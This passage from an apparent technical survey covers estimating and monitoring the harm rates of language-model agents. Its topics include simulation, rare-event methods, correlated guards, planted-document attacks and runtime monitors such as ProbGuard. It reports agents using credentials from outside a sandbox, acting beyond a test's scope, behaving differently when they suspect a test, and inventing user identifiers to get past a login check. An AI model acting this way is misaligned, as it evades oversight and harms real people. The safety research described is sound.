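*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian stopping rules for evaluating language models. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the data and the starting assumptions, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect it. It describes what to believe given those assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that 95% credible intervals will contain the true rate 95% of the time. The paper also warns that stopping decisions may become invalid if the language model changes during the evaluation.

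### Choices without probabilities

A simulator has to resolve every nondeterministic choice, and PRISM's does so by picking among the options with equal probability. In the model where the log-clearing agent reads either an ordinary or a planted document before each command, simulation estimates the probability of harm at 1.8%. This is neither the minimum (0.28%) nor the maximum (3.8%) found by exact checking.

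The estimate also depends on how the developer writes the model. If the same model lists nine kinds of ordinary document and one planted kind, the simulator picks the planted one a tenth of the time, and the estimate falls to 0.56%. The requirement of at most 1% then appears to hold, although the worst case is still 3.8%. Running the real scaffold has the same problem, because whoever sets up the tests decides how often a planted document appears.

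Some tools draw many policies at random and estimate the probability of harm under each. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that this can only bound the maximum from below, because the tool may have missed a worse policy. Twenty independent yes/no choices give about a million policies, and only one of them may have the highest probability of harm.

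Brázdil and colleagues bound the maximum from both sides by keeping a lower and an upper bound for every choice in every state, starting at 0 and 1. Their algorithm simulates runs, and when it has sampled enough outcomes of a choice, it replaces that choice's bounds with the average bounds of the states that followed. It stops when the two bounds at the starting state are close enough, which gives a PAC guarantee. The algorithm also has to find the loops in which a policy could remain forever, which it does statistically by checking whether a run has stayed within the same few states for a long time. This shows that such a guarantee is possible, but Kueffner and colleagues note that the method needs an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples.

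Their own method assumes that the developer knows which transitions are possible. It gives each choice in each state a share of the permitted error and its own confidence sequence, updates the bounds after every step, and directs further sampling to the choices that currently look most likely to reach the target. The most efficient version directly bounds the average value of the next state instead of estimating each transition probability. On standard benchmarks, the method needed about a fiftieth as many samples as the previous state of the art.

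To use this on a real agent, the tester must make the choices, for example by planting documents and scripting the user's answers. The method also needs a finite list of states, so it loses the main advantage of counting complete runs.

### Runs without a time limit

A simulated run has to end before it can be classified. For a question such as "does the agent ever cause harm?", PRISM follows each run for up to 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if any run is still undecided. Most scaffolds have their own step limit, which ensures that runs end. For the others, a developer can cut runs off after a fixed number of steps, but the estimate then applies only to those steps. For the agent that keeps checking on a backup, a cutoff at 500 checks gives a success rate of about 39%, although every run would eventually succeed.

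For a model, the simulator can also stop a run once it enters a group of states it can't leave. Budde and colleagues explain that recognising such a group from samples requires extra information, such as the smallest transition probability, and enough memory to store the visited states. In most models, each final state leads only back to itself, so the end of a run is easy to detect.

Average costs are harder to estimate than probabilities, because a very rare run can be very expensive. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, an outcome that occurs about once in 1,000 runs accounts for the whole average. A standard 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only 39% of the time, because most samples of that size miss the rare outcome. Without a limit on the cost of a run, sampling alone can give a valid lower bound on the average but no valid upper bound.

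A limit also makes an upper bound possible. Suppose the three-round log-clearing agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens per run, and 1,000 runs use 3,250 tokens on average. The method that Budde and colleagues recommend allows for the measured distribution being off by up to 4.3 percentage points. The upper bound treats 4.3% of the runs as having used the whole budget, and the lower bound treats the 4.3% that used the most tokens as having used none. This gives a range of about 2,900 to 7,500 tokens. A budget closer to the agent's actual use would lower the upper end.

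### Rare events

Simulation is least efficient for the rare harms that matter most in a safety analysis. Showing with 95% confidence that harm occurs in at most one run in a million takes about three million runs without harm. Two methods can reduce the number of runs, but both require more of an agent than ordinary testing does.

Importance sampling makes a rare event more frequent in simulation, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose the log-clearing agent hands over to a person after a failed round, so that 0.2% of tasks end in harm. The developer simulates a model in which 50% of commands are destructive instead of 2%, and counts each harmful run as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a run. A sample of 1,000 runs then contains about 50 harmful runs instead of two, and the weighted share of harmful runs is still 0.2% on average.

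In a fitted model this is easy. With a real agent, the developer needs a second language model that misbehaves more often. The weight of a run is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, multiplied over every token in every reply. When runs are long, these weights can vary enormously. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which develops the method for language models, also warns that if the second model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces, the few samples of it get huge weights, and the estimate can collapse even when the sample contains many failures of other kinds.

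Splitting uses only the original language model. It pauses a group of partial runs, copies those that seem likely to reach the rare event and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to compensate. Suppose 10 of 100 partial runs look risky, and each run carries a weight of 0.01. The developer continues 50 copies drawn from the risky runs, each with weight 0.002, and 50 drawn from the other 90, each with weight 0.018. The risky group still has a total weight of 0.1, but it now gets half the computation. If five of its copies end in harm, they contribute 0.01 to the estimate.

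Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply this to single replies and group the unfinished texts by signals such as the language model's internal activity. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups. A poor choice makes the estimate less precise.

Copying an agent in the middle of a run is harder than copying an unfinished text, because its files, processes and databases must be copied too. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding agents to find where failed runs went wrong. They repeated the recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computer's software) and compared the output and the changed files after every step. This worked for 70 of 94 runs, and the others printed values that differed each time.

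The researchers continued each run many times from the restored points and measured how often the agent still succeeded. The result is a reachability probability for a point in a real run, with the complete history as the state. The main experiment used 15,576 continuations for 47 failed runs, an average of 331 per run. The containers had no network access, so the experiment did not test the hardest case to restore, in which an agent has already sent an email or made a payment. Leaving out runs that can't be restored would bias a splitting estimate if those runs were more or less dangerous than the rest.

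Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. At 64 of the 95 marked steps they tested, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. A language model's opinion that a run is going wrong may therefore be a poor guide to which runs to copy and where extra runs are worth the money.

### Complete runs or separate parts

For the log-clearing agent, a developer can either count harms in complete runs or measure the parts separately and combine the results, as in the interval model. In 1,000 complete runs with unlimited retries, about three should end in harm. The table compares what a developer could conclude from three harms with the results from separate measurements. In those measurements, 1,000 model calls produce 700 correct and 20 destructive commands, and the guard blocks 90% of its test cases.

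| Data | Range for harm, 85% confidence | Range for harm, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 complete runs, 3 harms | 0.10% to 0.71% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 1,000 model calls and 100 guard tests | 0.08% to 0.80% | 0.06% to 0.96% |
| 1,000 model calls and 10,000 guard tests | 0.16% to 0.48% | 0.14% to 0.54% |
| 3,510 complete runs, 10 harms | 0.17% to 0.46% | 0.14% to 0.52% |

As in the interval model, the 85% column for the separate measurements combines three 95% intervals, and the 95% column uses wider ones.

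With only 100 guard tests, the interval model does slightly worse than counting harms. It does better when one part is easy to test many times. Testing the guard on 10,000 commands, of which it blocks 9,000, requires no model calls and gives about the same precision as 3,500 complete runs. The guard tests are also safe, whereas the complete runs would cause about ten real accidents on a live server and so need a realistic copy of it. If the developer later replaces the guard, they have to repeat only the guard tests.

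The combined result, however, depends on the model of the loop. It assumes that the agent starts afresh after each blocked command and that the 10,000 test commands resemble the destructive commands the agent really proposes. If the guard misses 20% of real destructive commands instead of 10%, the true probability of harm is 0.57%, which is outside the combined range even at 95% confidence. Estimating from complete runs requires neither assumption, because the runs include what the guard and the agent actually do, but the runs must still be independent and have the same mix of tasks as deployment.

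A developer can check the combined result with a modest number of complete runs. Three harms in 1,000 runs would be consistent with the combined range of 0.14% to 0.54%. Twelve harms would give a range of 0.62% to 2.09%, entirely above the combined range, and the developer would then have to find out which assumption had failed.

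## Dependent calls, attackers and changed models

When complete runs disagree with a fitted chain, the first assumption to question is that the chain's probabilities are fixed and independent. The calls in a run may share a difficulty that the chain doesn't model, an attacker may be choosing the inputs, or the language model may have changed since the developer collected the log.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

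Suppose the log-clearing agent gets the command right with probability 0.95 per round on half of its tasks and 0.45 on the other half. The average is still 0.70. Leaving harm aside, a chain with a = 0.70 predicts that all three rounds fail in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of tasks. The true figure is

(0.05³ + 0.55³) / 2 = 8.3%

The gap widens with more retries. With a limit of ten rounds, the chain predicts 0.0006%, but the true figure is 0.13%, more than 200 times as high.

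The chain is wrong because a failure is evidence that the task is hard. After one failed round, the task has a 92% probability of being hard, so the agent's chance of success drops from 70% in the first round to 49% in the second and 45% in the third. A decline like this in the log could also appear because the failed attempts in the prompt made the agent perform worse. A developer can tell the two causes apart by restarting the failed tasks with a clean prompt. The success rate will stay near 49% if the tasks are hard and return to about 70% if the prompt was the problem.

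Hidden difficulty also affects the probability of harm. With unlimited retries and c = 0.02 on every task, this probability rises from 0.28% to 0.33% because hard tasks take more rounds. If all the destructive commands come from the hard tasks, it rises to 0.44%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a general rule for repeated attempts at the same task. Let ξ be a hidden condition that all k attempts share, such as the task's difficulty, and let p(ξ) be the probability of success under that condition, with average R. If the attempts are independent once ξ is fixed, then

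P(all k succeed) = E[p(ξ)^k] ≥ R^k

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − E[(1 − p(ξ))^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^k

Both inequalities follow from Jensen's inequality. The curves p^k and (1 − p)^k bend upwards, so their average over varied values of p is higher than their value at the average p. For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if p is the same under every condition. In the example, all three attempts succeed on 47% of tasks instead of 34%, and at least one succeeds on 91.7% instead of 97.3%.

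To check for such hidden conditions, the paper proposes comparing the measured share of tasks with k successes to R^k. For k = 2, the difference equals the variance of p, so running every test task twice is enough to estimate it. In the example, both attempts succeed on 55.25% of tasks, compared with 49% under independence. The difference of 0.0625 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25, which is how far each kind of task's success probability lies from the average.

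A shared prompt template or cached data can have the same effect as difficulty. At temperature zero, repeated attempts may be almost identical, so p is close to 0 or 1 for each task and a fresh attempt gains little. The inequalities don't cover retries within a run, because the agent sees its earlier failures. Those failures may help or mislead it, so the chain's error can go in either direction.

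#### Adding the task type to the state

The developer can fix this by recording the task type in the state and estimating separate rows for each type. In the example, the checker then computes that three rounds fail on 0.01% of easy tasks and 16.6% of hard ones. The developer can also adjust for a new mix of tasks without new runs. If 80% of tasks are hard, the overall failure rate is 13.3%. If nobody knows the future mix, the type can be a nondeterministic choice, which gives a worst case of 16.6%.

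Estimating c separately for each task type takes more data. A log of 1,000 proposed commands with 20 destructive ones gives a 95% interval for c of 1.2% to 3.1%. If the log is split evenly over ten task types, each type has 100 commands and about two destructive ones, and the interval for a type with exactly two is 0.2% to 7.0%. A type that makes up 5% of the tasks needs about 20 times as many total runs to get as many visits as a chain with a single type.

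The developer also has to know which feature makes a task hard. If "cluttered server" is a recorded type but difficulty still varies among cluttered servers, a smaller version of the same bias remains. The order tests for Markov chains can miss a condition that affects the whole run. Mixtures of several chains could represent unrecorded types, but *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves them to future work.

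### Bounds that hold under any correlation

Separate components can also fail together. Suppose the developer adds a second guard that, like the first, blocks 90% of destructive commands. If the guards fail independently, 1% get past both, and the probability of harm falls from 0.28% to 0.03%. If both guards miss the same commands, 10% still get through and the probability of harm stays at 0.28%.

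The tool-call monitor of Solko-Breslin and colleagues uses the highest risk that any correlation would allow, so it doesn't need an estimate of the correlation.

For example, a policy might forbid sending confidential material to an outside service. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and another 0.25, and the agent wants to send text based on both. Checking each message separately against a threshold of 0.5 would let the text through. If the two events are independent, the probability that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If they never occur together, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, which is the highest value possible under any correlation, so the monitor uses 0.70.

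#### The exact program and its relaxation

Longer runs combine many such steps. The monitor translates the agent's commands into rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. Under these rules, a copied file is sensitive if the original was, a merged file is sensitive if either source was, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed.

In the paper's example, the agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If redaction fails only when A is sensitive, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.1, the highest possible value. The merged file is then sensitive with probability up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30, compared with 0.272 under independence. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more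 would allow this one if it assumed independence, even though the risk could be 30%.

The exact method finds this maximum with a linear program. Its variables are the probabilities of each combination of true and false facts. These probabilities must add up to 1, satisfy the known bounds on the probability of each input fact, and be zero for combinations that break a rule. The program maximises the total probability of the combinations in which a leak occurs. With 30 facts there are more than a billion combinations, far too many to process before each tool call.

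The faster method tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts being true together. For 30 facts, that takes a table of 496 numbers. The rules can still be written as linear equations, because any rule can be broken into steps with at most two inputs, and for two inputs

P(x or y) = P(x) + P(y) − P(x and y)

The table must also be positive semidefinite, as every table from a real distribution is. This makes the problem a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. Some tables meet all the conditions without matching any real distribution, so the computed risk can be too high but never too low. A developer who knows that certain facts are independent or positively correlated can add this as a condition.

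#### Results

The researchers tested the monitor on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark, each with a data transfer added at the end, and on 377 agent runs from ATBench, which already contain transfers. They counted a transfer as unsafe if the exact program put its worst-case risk above a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. These are the ranges over the three thresholds on Intercode:

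| Method | Unsafe transfers blocked | Blocked transfers that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier solver that also allows for correlation | 100% | 97–98% |
| Sampling with independent failures | 60–70% | 100% |
| Separate threshold for each fact | 70–94% | 97–100% |

The 100% in the first column is mathematically guaranteed, because a risk estimate that is never too low can't miss a transfer that the exact program classifies as unsafe. The second column tests whether the bound is tight enough to avoid blocking safe transfers. On ATBench, the semidefinite program blocked a few safe transfers at the highest threshold, where 98.3% of its blocks were correct.

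The semidefinite program took 0.22 seconds on average on Intercode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. On six tasks about information leaks in cryptographic software, neither method made errors, but the semidefinite program was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 0.33 for Praline.

Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. In another experiment, the researchers specified that all input files were positively correlated, so sensitive files tended to occur together and the chance of at least one was lower than under independence. At the threshold of 0.2, only 61% of the transfers blocked by the method that assumes independence were unsafe, compared with 98% for the semidefinite program.

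None of these experiments measured actual leaks. The researchers randomly generated the classifier bounds and redaction failure rates for the agent benchmarks, and left out cases with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact program couldn't handle them. Longer runs are also harder for the method. If an agent merges 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the files' sensitivity is independent, and the monitor would block every transfer. The method also needs a rule for every command, which is difficult when an agent writes and runs its own scripts.

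### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow the attacker to know the tools, the policy and the failure rates, and to influence what the agent reads. But they assume the attacker can't change the failure rates. They suggest this could hold if the tools only process trusted inputs or are robust to manipulation, and leave testing the assumption to others. So even a bound that allows for every correlation can be far too low if an attacker makes one component fail more often.

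A measured frequency is an average over the inputs in the test. If the guard is a deterministic program that blocks 90% of destructive commands, it always misses the same 10%, rather than having a 10% chance of missing each command. An attacker needs to find only one command that the guard misses, and then g is 0 for as long as the attacker keeps using that command. Testing the guard on 10,000 destructive commands that no attacker had chosen would give a precise estimate of 0.90, but that estimate wouldn't apply to this attack.

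Attackers can also keep trying. A planted document that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts.

#### Leaving the input open

One response is to model the attacker's input as a nondeterministic choice, as in the MDP with a planted document. The maximum probability of harm there was 3.8%, which covers any pattern of ordinary and planted documents. But that model used g = 0.90 for both kinds. If the planted document names a command that the guard always misses, the maximum rises to 0.2/0.7, or 29%.

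The developer could go further and assume that the model might give any reply whenever it has read untrusted text. But this brings back the worst-case analysis, in which the maximum probability of harm is 100% unless the scaffold itself prevents the harm.

#### Measuring under attack

Another response is to have testers attack the agent and use the resulting success rates. The average over all their attacks is usually the wrong rate to use. Suppose testers write 50 planted documents and run the agent 20 times on each. The attacks succeed in 10% of runs overall, but one document succeeds in 14 of its 20 runs. An attacker who found that document would use it every time, so the model should use a rate near 70%. Luck may have inflated that rate, because the testers picked the most successful of 50 documents, so they should measure it again in new runs.

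Even then, the result is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, since someone may later write a more effective document. Attack tests can therefore show that a requirement fails, but not that it holds.

#### Contracts between layers

A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if the assumption is true. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for agents, each with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home:

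| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The plan, against the request and the rules, before the robot observes anything | Reject a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | Whether the current situation is one for which the robot is certified | Skip a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Each movement while it happens | Limit the force of the arm |

Each layer relies on what the layer before it guarantees. The paper argues that no single check can replace the three, because the information they need becomes available at different times. For example, no one can know before the visit whether a resident will step into the corridor. A developer could check a log-clearing agent in a similar way, starting with its plan, then the state of the server, then each command.

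If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each layer holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97. Like the bound of 0.70 for the two messages, this assumes nothing about correlation. The exact probability is the product of the first layer's rate, the second layer's rate among runs where the first held, and the third layer's rate among runs where both held. Rates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995 give 0.965.

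The paper gives another lower bound, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. That bound is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. Suppose the layers share one language model, and a fault in it disables all three in 10% of runs. The system is then safe in 90% of runs, but the formula gives 100% (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3).

Shared failures can lower or raise a system's failure rate, depending on its design. In the care home, each layer guards against a different danger, so the system counts as failing if any layer fails. For given layer failure rates, the system therefore fails least often when the layers fail together. When two guards check the same command, each backs up the other, so the second adds no protection if it fails whenever the first does.

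Attackers remain a problem under contracts because they can target the assumptions. The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request, so its guarantee doesn't cover instructions from a planted document. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees that weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong. Such guarantees require a measure of the distance between behaviours, which doesn't yet exist for the meanings of plans written in ordinary language. Their work is a position paper and reports no experiments with agents.

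Contracts are most useful when a layer's guarantee doesn't depend on a language model. If the operating system's permissions are set correctly and let the log-clearing agent delete files only in the log directory, the live database is safe even if c is 1. The developer can enforce such limits first, leave the attacker's remaining options open in the model, and use attack tests to find out how bad those options are.

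### A new model version

Every transition probability that involves a model call depends on the language model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts keep their structure after a model update, but the developer has to re-estimate the probabilities from new runs.

Replacing an agent's model can change its failure rate a lot. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A developer who switched to Mythos 5.2 but kept the old estimate would overstate this risk more than twelvefold, and one who went back to Mythos 5 but kept the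 new estimate would understate it by the same factor.

A newer version isn't necessarily safer on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version in between, describes the model's results on standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

The setting matters as much as the version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. The 95% interval for that rate is about 10% to 36%, but it applies only to this challenge under these conditions. Neither this rate nor the 39% from the sandbox scenarios is a sound estimate of the probability of harm for an office agent.

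### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, Pogorelec reports. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of this awareness's effect on behaviour.

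If a model misbehaves in 3.1% of test scenarios, but never in the share q that it suspects are tests, its rate in the other scenarios is 3.1% / (1 − q). That is 5.4% if q is 0.43 and 31% if q is 0.9. The real q for the sandbox scenarios may differ from the 43% in the audits.

Testing can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may do things that it would avoid in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because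 they recognised the test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested, like task difficulty, is a hidden condition that can affect a whole run. Developers can log both easy and hard tasks, but their test runs may contain few or no examples of how the model behaves when it is sure the situation is real, so adding suspicion to the state doesn't solve the problem. Making tests more like real use helps, as do records from deployment.

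### What new estimates can repair

If the probabilistic model's states and outcomes still fit after the language model is updated, a developer can run the agent again and replace the affected rows. Rows for network timeouts can usually stay. The guard's success rate may need new tests even if its code is unchanged, because the new language model may propose different destructive commands.

A small test can reveal a large change. In 30 scenarios, a rate of 39% produces about 12 incidents and a rate of 3.1% about one. Small changes take many more calls to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that c has risen from 0.02 to 0.03, the developer needs about 3,800 calls to each version. Measuring the log-clearing agent's harm rate to within 0.1 percentage points took about 37,000 runs, which would have to be repeated for every version. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on September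 1, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor ten weeks later, on November 9. Updating the estimates while the agent runs can spread out the work, but the data then come from the first users of a new version.

New estimates can't fix a chain that lacks needed states or outcomes. If the new version starts writing scripts that delete files without passing through the guard, the chain needs a new transition, and a better value for g won't help. More data of the same kind also can't correct for an attacker who adapts to the guard or a language model that behaves differently outside the test.

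## Learning and checking a model while the agent runs

A developer can also use a Markov model to monitor a run in progress. After each step, a monitor maps the agent's situation to a model state, looks up the probability of reaching a bad state from there, and intervenes if that probability exceeds a threshold. The monitor may stop the run, ask a person, or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The lookup can be fast because a model checker solves for all states together, so if the chain stays fixed, the developer can run the checker once and store each state's probability.

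Such a monitor helps only if the risk differs from state to state. The log-clearing agent has a single working state with a 0.28% risk of eventual harm, so any threshold would stop either every task at the start or none at all. In the version that reads a document before each command, an attacker has planted 1% of the documents. The risk there is 0.31% at the start and 2.1% just after the agent has read a planted document. A monitor with a 1% threshold would intervene then, before the agent proposes a command. This works only if the monitor can detect planted documents or some sign of them, such as an unfamiliar author.

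### A fork in the microwave

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind, which the latest version of the paper calls ProbGuard. The earlier discussion of estimation covers its smoothing and sample rule. In the original example, someone tells a household robot to heat a fork in the microwave. The chain has one state for each combination of whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on, plus a "finished" state. The unsafe state is the one where the fork is inside and the microwave is on.

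The probability of ever reaching the unsafe state is 0.04 at the start and rises to 0.34 once the fork is inside. If the limit is 0.05, the robot may begin the task, but the monitor intervenes as soon as the fork goes in, two steps before the unsafe state. The robot can then take the fork out.

A risk of 0.34 also means that about two thirds of the runs that reach this state would end safely if allowed to continue. Stopping is worthwhile when the risk exceeds V/(V + L), where V is the loss from an abandoned task and L is the loss from harm. A threshold of 0.05 therefore suits a developer who considers harm 19 times as bad as an abandoned task. A threshold below 0.04 would stop every run before its first step.

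### What a low threshold costs

The researchers tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent. In "stop" mode, the monitor ends a risky run. In "reflect" mode, it adds an alert to the prompt containing the safety rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. It then lets the agent choose its next action.

| Response | Risk threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
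|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reflect | 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The latest version of the paper states each threshold as a minimum probability of staying safe, so a risk threshold of 0.1 appears as 0.9. The first version's abstract reported "80.4% task completion" for reflect mode, but that figure is relative to the completion rate of the agent without a monitor. The actual completion rate is the 47.7% in the table.

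Without the monitor, the two rates add up to 100%. In stop mode at a threshold of 0.1, they add up to 13%, so the monitor stopped about 87% of runs. If the stopped runs would otherwise have ended as they did without the monitor, only 44% of them would have been unsafe, compared with 41% if runs had been stopped at random. Most of the safety gain at this setting therefore comes from stopping nearly every run. Reflect mode offers a much better trade-off. It lost less than half a completed task for each unsafe run it prevented, compared with 1.3 for stop mode.

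Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in agents, and they cite the reflect result, a 65% reduction in unsafe behaviour, in support of it. They give seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

Wang and Sun compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, a system that checks each action against hand-written rules. ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens on average because it ended risky runs early. But the latest version of the paper doesn't report how often AgentSpec's runs were unsafe or completed the task, so the comparison doesn't show which system is safer.

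The computation takes little time compared with a model call. Running PRISM took 430 milliseconds per decision, and looking up stored results took less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

### Early warnings and false alarms on the road

The researchers also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. Many traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light. To check these deadlines, they added a countdown to the model's state and treated running out of time as the bad state.

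ProbGuard issued a warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios. The abstract highlights a warning 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate at that threshold was 100%:

| Risk threshold | False alarms on safe runs | Average warning time, by scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds |

At the only threshold without false alarms, ProbGuard's shortest average warning time was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds it needs to compute. REDriver is an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. At its strictest threshold, it warned earlier than ProbGuard did at this setting in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms REDriver raised.

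### AgentGuard: updating the model during use

ProbGuard's chain doesn't change after deployment, but *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model while the agent runs. The developer defines states and actions by hand and adds a function call to the scaffold to report each transition. A background thread counts the transitions, updates an MDP, converts it to the PRISM language and periodically runs the Storm model checker on it. The program prints the results and can trigger a response when a value crosses a threshold.

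The example is RepairAgent, which fixes bugs using 14 tools. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code in 75% of cases and looks for similar function calls in the other 25%. Koohestani suggests three queries for such an agent: the maximum probability of success, the minimum expected number of cycles to completion, and the maximum probability of never writing a fix. A low success probability or a high expected number of cycles would prompt someone to intervene.

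Like TriCEGAR's indicators, these queries return extremes over all policies, so they may not reflect what the agent actually does. Suppose a repair agent searches in 90% of its steps and tries a fix in the other 10%, and half of its fixes work. It needs 20 steps on average to find a working fix, but the minimum query returns 2, the average for an agent that tries a fix at every step. The query would still return 2 if the agent searched in 99% of its steps and needed 200. The maximum probability of never writing a fix is 1 in both cases, because a policy could search forever. A Markov chain built from the recorded tool choices would reveal the repeated searching.

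AgentGuard is a proof of concept. The paper doesn't report how accurate its predictions were, how much time the checks took, or whether they prevented any failures. It warns that repeatedly checking the whole model could become slow for complex agents.

### How agents react to interventions

An accurate monitor can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from a partial run whether the agent would fail. The critic rated a failing example as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

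On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions reduced the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, and that of an agent on Qwen-3-8B from 57% to 53%. The success rate of an agent on GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%.

The effect depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the monitor, r the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

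change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, the Qwen agent had r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, so intervention should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of tasks. It failed 89%, and in the full test of 202 tasks its success rate rose from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 8.6%, depending on the type of intervention. Such a pilot gives only a rough value for d, because a failure rate of 89% leaves only five or six successes in 50 tasks.

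Better predictions would not have helped much on the question-answering tasks. The Qwen agent's success rate was 51% when the critic chose which actions to undo and 49% when actions were undone at random equally often. All the losses came from interventions in the first two steps, where the agent often already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until later in the run to intervene. A safety monitor can't always wait, because the agent's first command could delete a database.

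Agents also react badly to blocked actions. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026), mentioned earlier, found that blocking unsafe actions left few tasks both safe and correct. The agents recovered from a block in at most 21% of cases, and hardly ever in complex retail tasks. Many unsafe successes came from agents that made up user identifiers to get past a login check.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short Python checks that inspect a tool call and the database just before the call runs, and block the call if they find a specific error. Blocking can also raise task success, because some of the blocked calls would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. The checks don't predict the rest of the run.

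### When the monitor changes the log

A chain learned without the monitor no longer describes the agent once the monitor is on, because agents react to interventions. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs recorded before deployment. After an alert, the robot's prompt contains a warning about the fork, but the model state is still "fork inside, microwave off" and the stored risk is still 0.34. The true risk may be much lower, or higher if the alert confuses the agent. The monitor may also keep sending alerts while the robot is already reaching for the fork.

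The developer can add a variable that records whether the agent has received a warning, and estimate separate rows from runs with the monitor on. Warning, stopping and continuing then become choices in an MDP, and the checker can compute the best one in each state. Lowering the threshold still requires new runs, because the monitor would then send warnings in states where the agent has never received one.

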